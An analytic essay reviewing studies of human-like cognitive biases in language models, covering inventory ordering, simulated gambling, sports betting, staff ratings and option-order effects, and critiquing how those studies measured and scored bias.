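Suppose a product sells for 12 francs and costs the seller 9, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The underage cost is 3 francs and the overage cost is 9, so the ratio is 3/12, or 25%. The seller should order 75 units, because there is a 25% chance that demand is 75 or lower. If the product costs only 3 francs, the ratio is 75% and the best order is 225.

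Maurice Schweitzer and Gérard Cachon gave people both versions in an experiment published in 2000. On average, people ordered 134 units of the costly product and 177 of the cheap one. Each figure lies between the best order for that product and the average demand of about 150, an error known as the pull-to-centre effect. According to *OptiRepair* (2026), later research found that experience reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it.

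*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B, a small open model from Meta, on the same two products. The models placed orders over 15 rounds, aiming to maximise profit, and learned the actual demand after each round. The table shows their average orders and the expected profit per round from ordering those amounts every time.

| | Order, cheap product | Expected profit (francs) | Order, costly product | Expected profit (francs) |
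|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 1,017 | 75 | 114 |
| People | 177 | 970 | 134 | 45 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 980 | 175 | −85 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 968 | 169 | −60 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 896 | 158 | −24 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o made roughly the same error as people when ordering the cheap product, and it would have cost them only about 4% or 5% of the possible profit. All three models ordered so much of the costly product that they would lose money on average.

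The pull-to-centre effect can't explain the orders for the costly product, because they are above average demand and the best order is below it. The models seem to have largely ignored the cost. The best response to the higher cost is to order 150 fewer units. People ordered 43 fewer, GPT-4 and GPT-4o ordered 7 fewer, and LLaMA-8B ordered slightly more.

*Does smarter AI generate more human errors?*, an article by the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school publicising the study, reports that GPT-4 over-ordered by 70% more than people, based on average distances from the best order of 100 units for GPT-4 and 59 for people. The human figure is uncertain, though. Liu and colleagues also score how far each order moved from average demand towards the best order, and these scores imply that people who started with the costly product ordered about 170 units of it. That is hard to reconcile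 with the human average of 134, and it would put the models' orders close to the human range.

### The first product and the latest demand

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models stayed anchored to the first product they saw. Part of their evidence is that GPT-4 moved its orders towards the latest demand about as often after the product changed (80% of the time) as before (77.5%). But a model that always follows the latest demand would do the same without any anchoring.

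The orders are better evidence. GPT-4o ordered about 179 units of the costly product when it started with the cheap one, and about 158 when it started with the costly one. For GPT-4, the difference was only about 7 units.

The models also seemed to chase the latest demand. This is a mistake because the prompt states how likely each level of demand is, so the last round's demand adds no information. After the largest gaps between order and demand, GPT-4 moved its next order towards that demand 86% or 93% of the time, depending on which product came first. GPT-4o did so 100% or 83% of the time. People did so less than 40% of the time and usually left their order unchanged.

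This measure exaggerates demand chasing. An unusually large order is probably above demand, and the next order will probably be smaller, even if the model ignores demand. A program that picked every order at random from 1 to 300 would move towards the latest demand 67% of the time, and 83% after the largest quarter of gaps. The models' orders varied less than random orders would, so at least some of the chasing is probably real. In its written explanations, GPT-4 also treated small changes in demand as new trends. But the published prompt gives only the last round's result and the total profit so far, which may have encouraged the models to focus on the latest demand.

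### What the formula changed

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues included the formula for the best order in the prompt. GPT-4o followed it almost perfectly, while GPT-4 sometimes calculated an order and then changed it. In one example, it calculated 225 units but ordered 210 to reduce the risk of leftover stock. The paper describes this as a correct calculation followed by overthinking, but it places the example in the test with the costly product, where the best order is 75. Either GPT-4 calculated the wrong ratio or the paper mislabelled the example.

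A third experiment raised demand to between 901 and 1,200 units, so any order in this range would make a profit. GPT-4 ordered 1,112 units when the best order was 1,125, and 980 when it was 975. CUHK Business School quotes Chen as saying that GPT-4 talked itself out of the right answer even with "zero financial risk". However, these errors are only 13 and 5 units, compared with 43 and 100 in the first experiment. The prompt again included the formula, so the experiment can't show whether the formula or the guaranteed profit reduced the errors. The size of the profit was still uncertain, since an order of 1,112 units of the cheap product could earn anything from 7,476 to 10,008 francs.

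The researchers call their result a "paradox of intelligence" because GPT-4 seemed less rational than GPT-4o. Without the formula, the two models made very similar errors in the original test, so the contrast mainly reflects how well they followed it. GPT-4o is also GPT-4's successor, so it is debatable which is more intelligent.

### Inventory tests on newer models

*AIM-Bench* (2025) gave models 20 rounds of the newsvendor problem, and *OptiRepair* reports that their orders also stayed too close to average demand. Chen says that newer models still show biases, though not always for the same reasons.

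In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini with a standard ordering formula on 1,320 inventory problems. Unlike newspapers, unsold stock carried over to the next period, and some deliveries arrived late or not at all.

Costs had little effect on how much Gemini 3 Flash ordered, as with GPT-4. It had stock left over in 74% of periods when a missed sale cost as much as storing a leftover unit, and in 76% when a missed sale cost 19 times as much. For the formula, that share rose from 47% to 60%.

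Even so, Gemini 3 Flash did better than the formula overall, scoring 0.494 against 0.445 on a scale where 1 means meeting all demand with no leftover stock. It could recognise that a delivery was lost or that swimwear sells better in summer, which the formula couldn't. When demand was stable, the formula scored 0.802 and the model 0.653, partly because the model sometimes treated random variation as a real change. The best automated method, at 0.538, gave the model the formula's recommendation, which it could accept or reject. In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, results improved further when a person made the final decision.

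### A slot machine that loses money

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, studied how models respond to losses. They gave six models $100 each to play a simulated slot machine. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so each dollar staked returned 90 cents on average. A player who knows this and wants to maximise expected value should stop immediately.

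Each model played 1,600 games with a fixed stake of $10 and another 1,600 in which it chose the stake, from $5 to $100. A game ended when the model stopped or ran out of money.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed stake | Bankrupt, free stake | Average loss, free stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21% | $11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6% | $7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 48% | $27 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 21% | $52 |
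| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72% | $60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5% | $17 |

This comparison favours the fixed stake, because a player who stakes $10 at a time can't go bankrupt in fewer than ten rounds, and every model played fewer than ten on average. Lee and colleagues therefore ran another test on three of the models, in which the model either had to stake a set maximum every time or could stake any amount up to it. Free choice still increased bankruptcies, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum.

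A test on Llama 3.1 8B helps explain why. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games with a fixed stake of $70, and in 5% when it chose a stake of up to $70 at the start and had to keep it. When it could choose a new stake every round, it went bankrupt in 85% of games, even though its average stake was less than half as large as with the fixed $70. After losing $70, a player with that fixed stake has to bet the remaining $30 or stop, and Llama usually stopped. With smaller bets it kept playing, for 16 rounds on average, and most players who keep playing a losing game eventually go bankrupt.

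The models also took more risk after losing. When they could choose how much to bet, the share of their remaining money that they bet rose by 58% after a single loss. Part of this increase occurs because the same bet is a larger share of a smaller total. A player who bets $20 out of $100, loses, and bets $20 again has gone from betting 20% of their money to 25%.

Many of the prompts did not give the odds, so not every bet was a clear mistake. But some models still gambled after the researchers told them that the game loses money on average and that stopping immediately is best. When the models could choose their own stakes, up to $70, this information reduced the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 82% to 47% for Llama.

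Increasing bets to recover losses is a recognised sign of problem gambling, so the models' behaviour resembles a human error. Lee and colleagues did not have people play the same games, so we can't tell from their results whether the models' error was larger than people's.

### Gambling vocabulary and the gambler's fallacy

Lee and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning for phrases such as "overdue", "bound to win" and "recover", which they treated as signs of distorted thinking, including the gambler's fallacy (the belief that a win is due after a run of losses). They acknowledge that this method measures wording and that nobody checked it against human judgement. A search for "due for" would also count a sentence explaining that the player is not due for a win.

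The published examples don't clearly show the fallacy. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that three losses suggested "a potential cold streak". Expecting a cold streak to continue is the opposite mistake, yet one of the phrase lists includes both cold streaks and overdue wins under the gambler's fallacy. In another example, GPT-4.1 mini mentioned the temptation to bet more after three losses, but warned that this could use up its money.

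Talk of recovering losses became more common with free stakes in five of the six models, which was the most consistent change. Wanting to recover losses is a poor reason to keep betting, but it isn't a belief about the odds, as the gambler's fallacy is. Talk of patterns and streaks became less common in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, the two models that went bankrupt most often. If the gambler's fallacy had caused the bankruptcies, we would expect such talk to have become more common.

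The bet sizes don't show whether the models believe in the gambler's fallacy either. Someone who believes in it should bet more after a loss and less after a win. The models' bets rose relative to their money after both, but the researchers counted every decrease as zero, so they couldn't have detected a tendency to bet less after a win. A better test would be to ask the model to estimate its chance of winning before each bet. The evidence so far shows that models continue a losing game and use gamblers' vocabulary, but not that they think a win is due.

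### Betting on a football season

Newer models also lose money when they bet. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had leading models bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The models received detailed statistics and past odds, could write their own prediction programs, and learned the results after each matchday. Every model lost money on average over five runs. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average loss of 8%, and several models lost everything in some runs.

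The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a formula for the stake that makes a bettor's money grow fastest in the long run. If a bet wins with probability *p* and pays a profit of *r* for each dollar staked, the bettor should stake this fraction of their money:

(*rp* − (1 − *p*)) / *r*

At even odds, a bettor with a 55% chance of winning should stake 10% of their money. For the slot machine, *p* is 0.3 and *r* is 2, so the formula gives −5%, which means the bettor should not bet.

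The football bets are harder because the bettor has to estimate *p*. The bookmaker's margin was about 5.3%, so a bettor who predicts no better than the bookmaker loses about 5 cents per dollar staked. At that rate, staking a total of 1.6 times the starting money over the season would lose 8%. The rules required at least one bet per matchday but allowed bets of a penny, so a model could have kept nearly all its money by betting pennies when its predictions were uncertain. Grady and colleagues found that the models did not properly allow for errors in their own estimates, which is closer to overconfidence than to the gambler's fallacy.

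### Rating staff with and without objective data

When a manager rates an employee, often no later result reveals a mistake. Human ratings are typically lenient, with far more high grades than low ones, and they cluster around the middle grade. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, a discussion paper from the labour economics network IZA, tested whether GPT-5 mini has the same biases. The model got no feedback between ratings, so the decision was repeated only in the sense that the same bias could affect every rating.

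In the first setting, GPT-5 mini rated the chief executives of the companies in the S&P 500 share index, given only their names and companies. On a general five-point scale, it gave about 60% the middle grade, "meets expectations". The researchers then told the model to give the lowest grade to executives in the bottom fifth. It gave that grade to only 0.2% of all the executives, or about one person instead of a hundred. When the model rated five executives at once, the figure rose only to 0.8%.

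This pattern is human-like, but the middle grades are not necessarily a mistake, because a rater who knows little about someone minimises the expected error by grading near the middle. That doesn't explain why the model gave so many more high grades than low ones.

The second setting used job applications that GPT-5 mini had itself written at five levels of quality. On the general scale, the model was again too lenient. When it rated five applications at once and was told to sort them into fifths, it gave each grade to about 20% of the applications. The benchmark is imperfect because an application the model tried to write badly may not have been bad enough to deserve the lowest grade.

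The third setting had objective data. In an earlier experiment, workers had typed out text from 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. Supervisors saw a worker's score on one random page and estimated the worker's score on all ten. They also knew that the average worker got 42.5% right. GPT-5 mini received the same information.

One page is weak evidence, so a good estimate lies between the page score and the average. For a worker who got 30% right on the page, GPT-5 mini's ratings averaged about 36%, very close to the best estimate. The supervisors' ratings also averaged about 36% when the ratings had no consequences. But individual supervisors gave very different ratings for the same score, while the model's ratings barely varied, so the model's were about 9 points closer to the truth.

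When the rating determined the worker's bonus, the supervisors' ratings rose by almost 10 points, while GPT-5 mini's didn't change. The model's advantage in accuracy then grew to nearly 13 points.

The objective score may not have been the only reason for the improvement, since the prompt also described how workers performed in general. When told to sort workers into fifths, the model was not lenient and did not favor the middle grade. But on the general scale, which doesn't define "meets expectations", it still gave 56.5% of workers the middle grade.

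## When a biased answer shows a biased model

Most of the evidence for bias in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has the same form. A researcher asks a question that misleads people, the model gives the answer that most people give, and the researcher concludes that the model has the bias. That conclusion depends on four assumptions:

1. The answer is wrong on any reasonable reading of the question.
2. The model worked the answer out, rather than repeating something it had read about a famous problem.
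3. The model would answer the same way if irrelevant details changed, such as the order of the options.
4. The model makes the same error on other questions about the same bias.

Concluding that a model is free of a bias requires similar assumptions. Some results are invalid because the scoring is wrong, as in the nurse-staffing and supplier vignettes. The smartphone vignette is also scored wrongly, and it suggests how GPT-4 arrived at its answer.

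### The question about returned smartphones

The vignette is the Inventory version of the disease problem. One in 1,000 units of a smartphone is defective, and 5% of the phones customers return aren't damaged. The question is how likely a returned phone is to be defective. On a plain reading, the answer is 95%, and the 1-in-1,000 defect rate is irrelevant.

Chen and colleagues scored 1.96%, the answer to the disease problem, as correct. But in the vignette, 5% is a share of the returned phones, not of all the good phones. The answer would be 1.96% if customers returned 5% of the good phones and every defective one. Out of 1,000 phones, the store would then get back about 50 good ones and one defective one.

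The paper scored GPT-4 as correct in all 30 calls. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4 matched the numbers to the disease problem and applied the usual formula without checking what the 5% referred to. It may instead have inferred what the researchers meant to ask. Either way, the result is poor evidence that GPT-4 can identify when a base rate matters. The paper would have scored a careful reader's answer of 95% as biased, and a manager who relied on GPT-4's answer might put broken phones back on sale.

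The Operations version, about a detector that wrongly flags 5% of widgets, is worded properly. GPT-4 always answered it correctly too, which is better evidence that it could apply Bayes' rule in a new setting.

### Tests that the model may have read before

Contamination means that a test, or its answer, was in the model's training text. A contaminated test can measure memory instead of reasoning. Articles about the famous problems usually explain the right answer, so contamination should mostly make a model look less biased than it is. It therefore doesn't easily explain why GPT-4 failed the Linda problem and the four-card task. But the same articles also report the wrong answer that most people give, and a model could repeat that instead.

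The business vignettes were new, so they partly test whether the models relied on memory. If the models had, their results should have changed with the wording, but in most tests the results didn't change. In the bus-stop task, the models did better on the new versions than on the original. Their odds of an error were about a sixth as high when the question was about choosing suppliers, and a third as high when it was about delivery trucks.

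The cognitive reflection test gives a different picture for GPT-3.5. The study shows the results for each puzzle as graphs, but its test statistics match these numbers of correct answers out of 30:

| Puzzle | Model | Standard | Inventory | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and widgets | GPT-3.5 | 26 | 22 | 17 |
| Machines and widgets | GPT-4 | 30 | 26 | 30 |
| Lily pads | GPT-3.5 | 25 | 18 | 6 |
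| Lily pads | GPT-4 | 30 | 25 | 30 |

The study reports a p-value of 1 for GPT-3.5 on the Operations version of the lily-pad puzzle. It tested only whether *more* than half of the answers were right, so this p-value doesn't imply an even split. A score of 6 out of 30 also gives a p-value of almost exactly 1.

GPT-3.5 gave 25 correct answers when a patch of lily pads doubled every day, but 6 on a puzzle with the same structure in which a machine's output doubled instead. Chen and colleagues think known puzzles were no easier for GPT-3.5, but they base this on follow-up tests of only the Standard and Inventory contexts, which leave out the largest drop. Memory may not fully explain the drop, since a sentence about throughput after a calibration is also harder to follow than one about lily pads.

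GPT-4 did almost as well on the new puzzles. It was right 25 times even in the Inventory version of the lily-pad puzzle, which changes the famous answer. However, new wording can't rule out contamination completely, because a model may match the new story to a familiar problem, as GPT-4 seems to have done with the smartphones.

### The order and labels of the options

A model's choice can also depend on how the question lists the options. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, tested this on the same June 2023 version of GPT-4. They gave it three sets of items, such as lists of five countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first.

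They asked each question in 32 ways, covering every combination of letters or symbols as labels, two label orders, two set orders, "closer" or "farther", and asking or not asking for an explanation. Each set therefore appeared equally often in each position and under each label. A model whose choice depended only on the sets' contents would pick the first option half the time.

GPT-4 picked it 63% of the time and preferred the label B to the label C 74% of the time. The effect was largest with the most natural wording, in which the sets were labelled A, B and C in that order and the question asked which was closer. With that wording, GPT-4 chose B 92% of the time.

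Some obvious remedies did little. In a second experiment with single words, GPT-4's preference for the first option was still 64% after it was told that the order and labels were random. Replacing letters with symbols weakened the preference for a label but strengthened the preference for the first position from 54% to 73%. Asking in all 32 ways and taking the majority answer removed the bias and, in a further test, also improved accuracy.

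Brucks and Toubia drew the sets at random, so many of the questions had no clear answer and small cues could sway the model's choice. Order should matter less when the model can calculate the answer. But many of the preference-based vignettes, such as the choice between two lotteries with the same expected value, also have no clear answer.

The order of the options can hide a bias as well as create one. All six versions of Chen and colleagues' framing test listed the certain option first. A model that always picked the first option would choose the certain programme whether the question mentioned lives saved or lives lost, and would appear immune to framing. GPT-4 preferred the certain option in every version. Its choice of the certain $3,000 showed that it doesn't always pick the first option, but only a version with the order reversed could show whether it was immune to framing. Kirshner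 sees the similar results across business contexts as evidence of reliability, but comparing contexts that list the options in the same order can't reveal an order effect.

Labels have already undermined conclusions about how closely models' moral judgements match people's. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* re-examined earlier research on this question and found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to alter the models' answers. The paper concludes that the earlier findings do not hold.

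### What thirty calls measure

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) point out in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* that answers vary both because the software picks words partly at random and because the model is sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Sending the same prompt 30 times measures only the variation from random word choice.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a researcher uses *k* wordings of a question and sends each one *n* times. If *b* is the spread of the error rate between wordings, and *w* is the spread between calls with the same wording, the standard error of the estimated error rate is:

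√(*b*²/*k* + *w*²/(*kn*))

Suppose a model makes an error in 50% of calls on average, but this rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With one wording and 30 calls, the standard error is about 22 points. A researcher who considers only the random variation between calls would estimate it at 8 points. Raising the number of calls to 1,000 would only lower the standard error to about 20 points. Spreading the original 30 calls across 30 different wordings would lower it to 9 points.

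The small p-values in Chen and colleagues' study apply to the exact wording of each question, not to other wordings or to a population of models. That may be enough for a company that always uses the same prompt, but a claim that GPT-4 is risk averse needs evidence from other wordings too.

Robustness tests often have the opposite weakness. According to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), they typically try many wordings but collect only one answer to each, usually at a temperature of zero, so they can't separate variation between prompts from variation between answers to the same prompt. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh list the prompts a researcher could defend, varying choices such as the model, the temperature and the framing. They applied this to three questions from an American election survey,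 with 2,592 combinations across six models.

### The same two models in a larger study

*A Warning for AI Biases at Work*, a summary hosted by the Wharton School, reports a much larger test of the same June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It covers six experiments with 40,000 trials in total, and 1,000 for each condition. The researchers preregistered the experiments, meaning that they recorded their plans in advance. Four of the biases overlap with those in Chen and colleagues' study. For that study, the table gives the results in the Standard context:

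| Bias | GPT-3.5, Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Wharton | GPT-4, Chen and colleagues | GPT-4, Wharton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda problem | Error in at least 70% of calls | Biased in 8.5% | Error in at least 70% of calls | Biased in 98.7% |
| Availability | No bias | Biased in 19% | No bias | Biased in 93.2% |
| Endowment effect | No effect | Opposite to people's | Human-like | Biased |
| Framing | Mostly chose the certain option | Chose the risky option in 85% | Mostly chose the certain option | Chose the risky option in 3% |

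The two studies' results for GPT-4 mostly agree, except on availability, which Chen and colleagues tested with a counting problem that the model could solve with a formula. The results for GPT-3.5 conflict sharply. On the Linda problem, the same version of GPT-3.5 was biased in most calls in one study and in fewer than one in ten in the other. GPT-3.5's results also varied between the contexts that Chen and colleagues used. For example, it chose the certain option in only 7% of calls when the framing question was about sales. Differences in wording may therefore explain part of the conflict.

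The Wharton study told the models to play a research participant, whereas Chen and colleagues sent only the question. A model that gives the typical human error while playing a participant may be correctly predicting how people answer rather than making a mistake. Imitation can't explain every result, though. GPT-3.5 showed the reverse of the human endowment effect, and GPT-4 showed the reverse of human anchoring, which is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number mentioned earlier.

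The two studies' counts of biases also aren't comparable. The Wharton summary reports bias at the 0.001 level in all six experiments for GPT-4 and in four for GPT-3.5. With 1,000 calls per condition, a difference of about 7 percentage points between conditions reaches that level. With the other study's 30 calls per condition, even the looser 0.01 level requires about 33 points. A framing effect of 15 points would therefore count as a bias in the Wharton study but would not be significant in the other.

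GPT-4's answers also varied much less than GPT-3.5's in all six experiments. GPT-4 gave the biased answer to the Linda problem almost every time, so a user who repeats a question and keeps getting the same answer may be wrong to take that as a sign that the answer is right.

### Comparing each question with a control

A researcher needs many questions about the same bias to show that an error is general. Showing that the bias causes the error also requires a control version of each question, without the feature that is supposed to trigger the bias, as in Huang and colleagues' benchmark.

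Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 30,000 such pairs, covering 30 biases and 200 management scenarios. In one anchoring test, a marketing manager decides what percentage of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. In the control version, the model only has to give the percentage. In the other version, it must first answer whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. GPT-4o filled in the details of each scenario, and a manual check of 300 tests found three with flaws that could affect the result.

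Malberg and colleagues gave the tests to 20 models at a temperature of zero and reversed the order of the options in half of the tests. For most biases, the size of the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so moving from 40% to 60% scores 0.33. This formula exaggerates changes near the bottom of the scale, since moving from 0% to 10% gets the maximum score of 1, while moving from 80% to 90% gets 0.11.

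Every bias appeared in at least some of the models. The average score was 0.41 for framing and 0.39 for anchoring. Two biases ran strongly opposite to people's. People tend to keep things as they are, and investors tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. The models leaned towards change in both cases.

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.40 for framing, although GPT-3.5 had shown no significant framing effect on Chen and colleagues' questions. GPT-4o scored 0.48 for framing and only 0.06 for the endowment effect, almost the reverse of GPT-4's results in the earlier study. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4 may explain part of this contrast, but the results are still a reason not to judge a bias from one famous question.

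Malberg and colleagues found no clear link between a model's capability and how biased it was. But their overall measure ignores the direction of each shift, so it also counts inconsistency as bias. A program that answered at random scored as more biased (0.54) than any of the models (0.32 to 0.41). A measure that included direction correctly gave the random program a score of about zero.

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected over 2.8 million responses from 45 models for *The Bias is in the Details*. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios for eight biases, made 25 variations of each, and presented every variation at five levels of detail. The models gave biased answers in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. More detail reduced most biases, by up to 14.9% for availability, but increased one, overattribution, by up to 8.8%. Overattribution is the tendency to explain behaviour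 by a person's character instead of their situation.

These percentages are hard to interpret because they aren't differences from a control. Most of the paper's sample questions offer two answers, one of which counts as biased, so a model that guessed at random would be "biased" on those questions half the time. Some of the scoring is also debatable. In one sample question, an electrician and a therapist are in a room, one in overalls and boots and the other in dress trousers and a shirt. Choosing the person in dress trousers as the therapist counts as bias, on the grounds that both people are equally likely to be the therapist. But electricians wear overalls far more often than therapists do, so the clothes are good evidence, and repeating the question would not correct the scoring.

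Huang and colleagues took their judgement tests from Malberg and colleagues' dataset, so the two benchmarks are not independent evidence. Adding a trigger moved the three models' answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points. On opinion questions, the same models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. The two measures use different scales, but the preference for the first option shows how easily an order effect could hide a modest cognitive bias in a test without controls. Huang and colleagues also reduced biased answers by altering the internal activity of two of the models, which suggests that the biases are not due only to the wording of the questions.

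Even in a well-controlled test, a difference in a model's answers shows bias only if whatever caused it should have been irrelevant. Malberg and colleagues chose the anchor of 87% at random, but nothing in the prompt indicated this. In a real conversation, a colleague who asks whether you plan to spend more than 87% probably has a reason for mentioning such a high figure, so adjusting your answer somewhat towards it could be sensible. A stricter test would state in the prompt that the number was chosen at random.

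### What GPT-4's errors imply about people

Some writers use these results to defend human reasoning. Psychologists have long treated overconfidence, the conjunction fallacy and the gambler's fallacy as evidence that people rely on crude shortcuts instead of reasoning with probabilities. GPT-4 computes probabilities, its developers optimised it heavily, and it does well on difficult exams. If it makes the same errors, a capable probabilistic system can make them, so they are weaker evidence that people don't reason with probabilities.

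Under Bayes' rule, the strength of the evidence is the chance of seeing these errors if people don't reason with probabilities, divided by the chance of seeing them if people do. Suppose the first chance is 90% and psychologists had assumed that the second was 10%. The errors would then multiply the odds that people don't reason with probabilities by nine. If GPT-4's answers show that the second chance is more like 50%, the errors multiply those odds by only 1.8. A bolder version of the argument is that the errors are signs of good design, because they come from sensible ways of coping with limited information.

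One objection to the argument is that GPT-4 learned from human text and just copies human mistakes. Defenders of the argument answer that a mere copy of the average internet user wouldn't do so well on exams. The training text also contains the right answer to the Linda problem, so anyone who makes this objection has to explain why GPT-4 learned the right answers to exam questions but not to that one. One possible explanation is that a language model predicts what a particular kind of writer would say in a given context, rather than what an average person would say, and that text following an exam question is likely to come from a more careful writer than text following a character sketch.

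A more serious objection is that GPT-4 assigns probabilities to words rather than to facts about Linda. Suppose 70% of the people who write about someone like Linda would rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". A model that predicted their text perfectly would produce that ranking 70% of the time. Its next-word probabilities would be correct, but the ranking would still break a rule of probability. A defence of human reasoning needs evidence that a system can reason well about the probability of events and still commit the conjunction fallacy, and GPT-4's errors therefore don't provide it.

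Training also complicates the comparison. GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, which suggests that some of its overconfidence came from OpenAI's tuning. Defenders can reply that calibration always depends on the choice of questions, and that the tuned model was more useful and at least as accurate.

Despite these objections, the cautious version of the argument holds in a limited form, which is that a system can use probabilities internally and still produce answers that violate them. The bolder version holds only if GPT-4's errors have the same causes as people's. But GPT-4 wrote coin tosses that alternated too often while correctly putting the chance of tails at 50%, and its choice between two options could depend on which one was labelled B.

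## Why a more capable model can be more biased

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on problems that have a formula, but in the textbook wording it showed nine of the 18 human biases, while GPT-3.5 showed six. This is possible because capability and bias are different measurements. Capability here means accuracy across many tasks, such as exam questions. One model is more biased than another if it makes a particular error more often, or if an irrelevant change in the question moves its answers further. Accuracy can therefore rise with capability on some tasks while bias grows on others. This doesn't mean that stronger models are more biased in general, and Malberg and colleagues found no clear link between capability and bias across 20 models.

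### More rational beliefs, more human preferences

The main evidence for this split comes from Bini and colleagues, who asked twelve models 16 questions, 100 times each. They tested a large recent model, a smaller recent one and an older one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The table shows how the shares of rational and human-like answers differed, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
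|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models against older ones | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Larger models against smaller ones | −33 | +22 | +24 | −16 |

All of these differences except the +22 are statistically significant. Google's models show the improvement in beliefs most clearly. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief-based questions, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. Anthropic's models show the opposite trend on the six preference-based questions. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four.

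In one of the preference questions, a shopper must decide whether to drive five minutes to save $5 on a calculator. In one version, the calculator costs $15 and the shopper is also buying a $125 jacket. In the other, the prices are swapped. The drive and the saving are the same, but people are more willing to go when the calculator is cheap. GPT-4 showed this human pattern in 81% of calls.

The trend in preferences rests on only six questions, and GPT-4's results were evenly split. It answered as people do on the questions about the calculator, gains and losses, and an urn with unknown contents. It answered rationally on the questions about delayed payments, a tiny chance of a large win or loss, and an even bet to win $110 or lose $100. Large models also differed from each other. In every call on the gains and losses question, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro switched their choice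 as people do, while Llama 3 70B answered rationally.

Another weakness of the comparison by size is that OpenAI's "larger" model may be the less capable one. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but GPT-4o came out a year later and scores slightly higher on the general-knowledge benchmark they report (88.7 against 86.5). Most of the model sizes are also unofficial estimates.

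GPT-4 also made the same error of belief in all 100 calls on one problem. Two urns contain red and green beads in the same proportions, one with 10 beads and one with 100. The player draws nine times from the small urn or 15 times from the large one, putting each bead back, and then guesses the majority colour. Because the beads go back, only the number of draws matters, so the large urn is the better choice. People tend to choose the small urn, perhaps because nine draws from ten beads seem to cover almost the whole urn. GPT-4 chose it too, while Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B always chose the large one.

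### Forecasts and stock charts

Bini and colleagues added two tasks that are closer to financial work, using the six models that could read charts. In the first, a model saw 40 past values of a series and forecast later ones. Each new value kept a fraction ρ of the last value's distance from the average, which was zero, and random noise did the rest:

*x*ₜ = ρ*x*ₜ₋₁ + noise

If ρ is 0.4 and the last value is 50, the best forecast is 20 for the next value and about 0.5 for five steps ahead. People expect high values to last longer than they do, as if ρ were larger.

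The one-step-ahead forecasts of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied values of ρ close to the true ones. The smaller models overestimated ρ, as humans do, especially when the true ρ was low. This matches the pattern for beliefs. In five-step-ahead forecasts, however, the large models also overestimated ρ.

That second result may look worse than it is, because the researchers estimate ρ by taking the fifth root of a five-step forecast, which magnifies small errors. Suppose the true ρ is 0.2 and the last value is 50. The best five-step forecast is then 0.016. A forecast of 0.5 is less than half a unit above that, a small error when the noise has a standard deviation of 20, but it implies a ρ of 0.40, twice the true value.

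The large models' one-step forecasts also became more biased when the researchers told them what kind of process generated the series. The same information had made no difference to people in the original experiment.

In the second task, models saw price charts for 1,000 real stocks and decided how much of a 1,000-unit budget to invest in each. People invest more when the price movements that stand out are increases. The researchers report that this "visual salience" had a more positive effect on the large models than on the small ones, and they count this as another preference that becomes more human-like as models get larger.

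The change was toward human behavior, but two of the small models had started with the opposite tendency, investing less in such stocks. Adding up the published estimates for one of the two salience measures gives an effect of about −0.002 for GPT-4, −0.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and +0.017 for Claude 3 Opus. So only Claude 3 Opus invested as people do, while the other two had mostly lost the opposite tendency.

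### Two results that don't fit

In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on both coin tosses and logic puzzles. It alternated more between heads and tails and chose the confirming cards more often. Neither task is a matter of preference, so GPT-4 should have done better.

The card result may not hold for GPT-4 in general. When Bini and colleagues used the same four cards, GPT-4 picked the right two in all 100 calls, and it also solved the Linda problem in all 100. The two groups probably used different versions of the model, since Bini and colleagues describe a GPT-4 that could read images and take in 128,000 tokens at once, which the June 2023 version could not. Bini and colleagues also presented the Linda problem as a choice between two statements instead of a ranking of eight. Written reasoning doesn't explain the success, because GPT-4 had to give its choice before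 its explanation.

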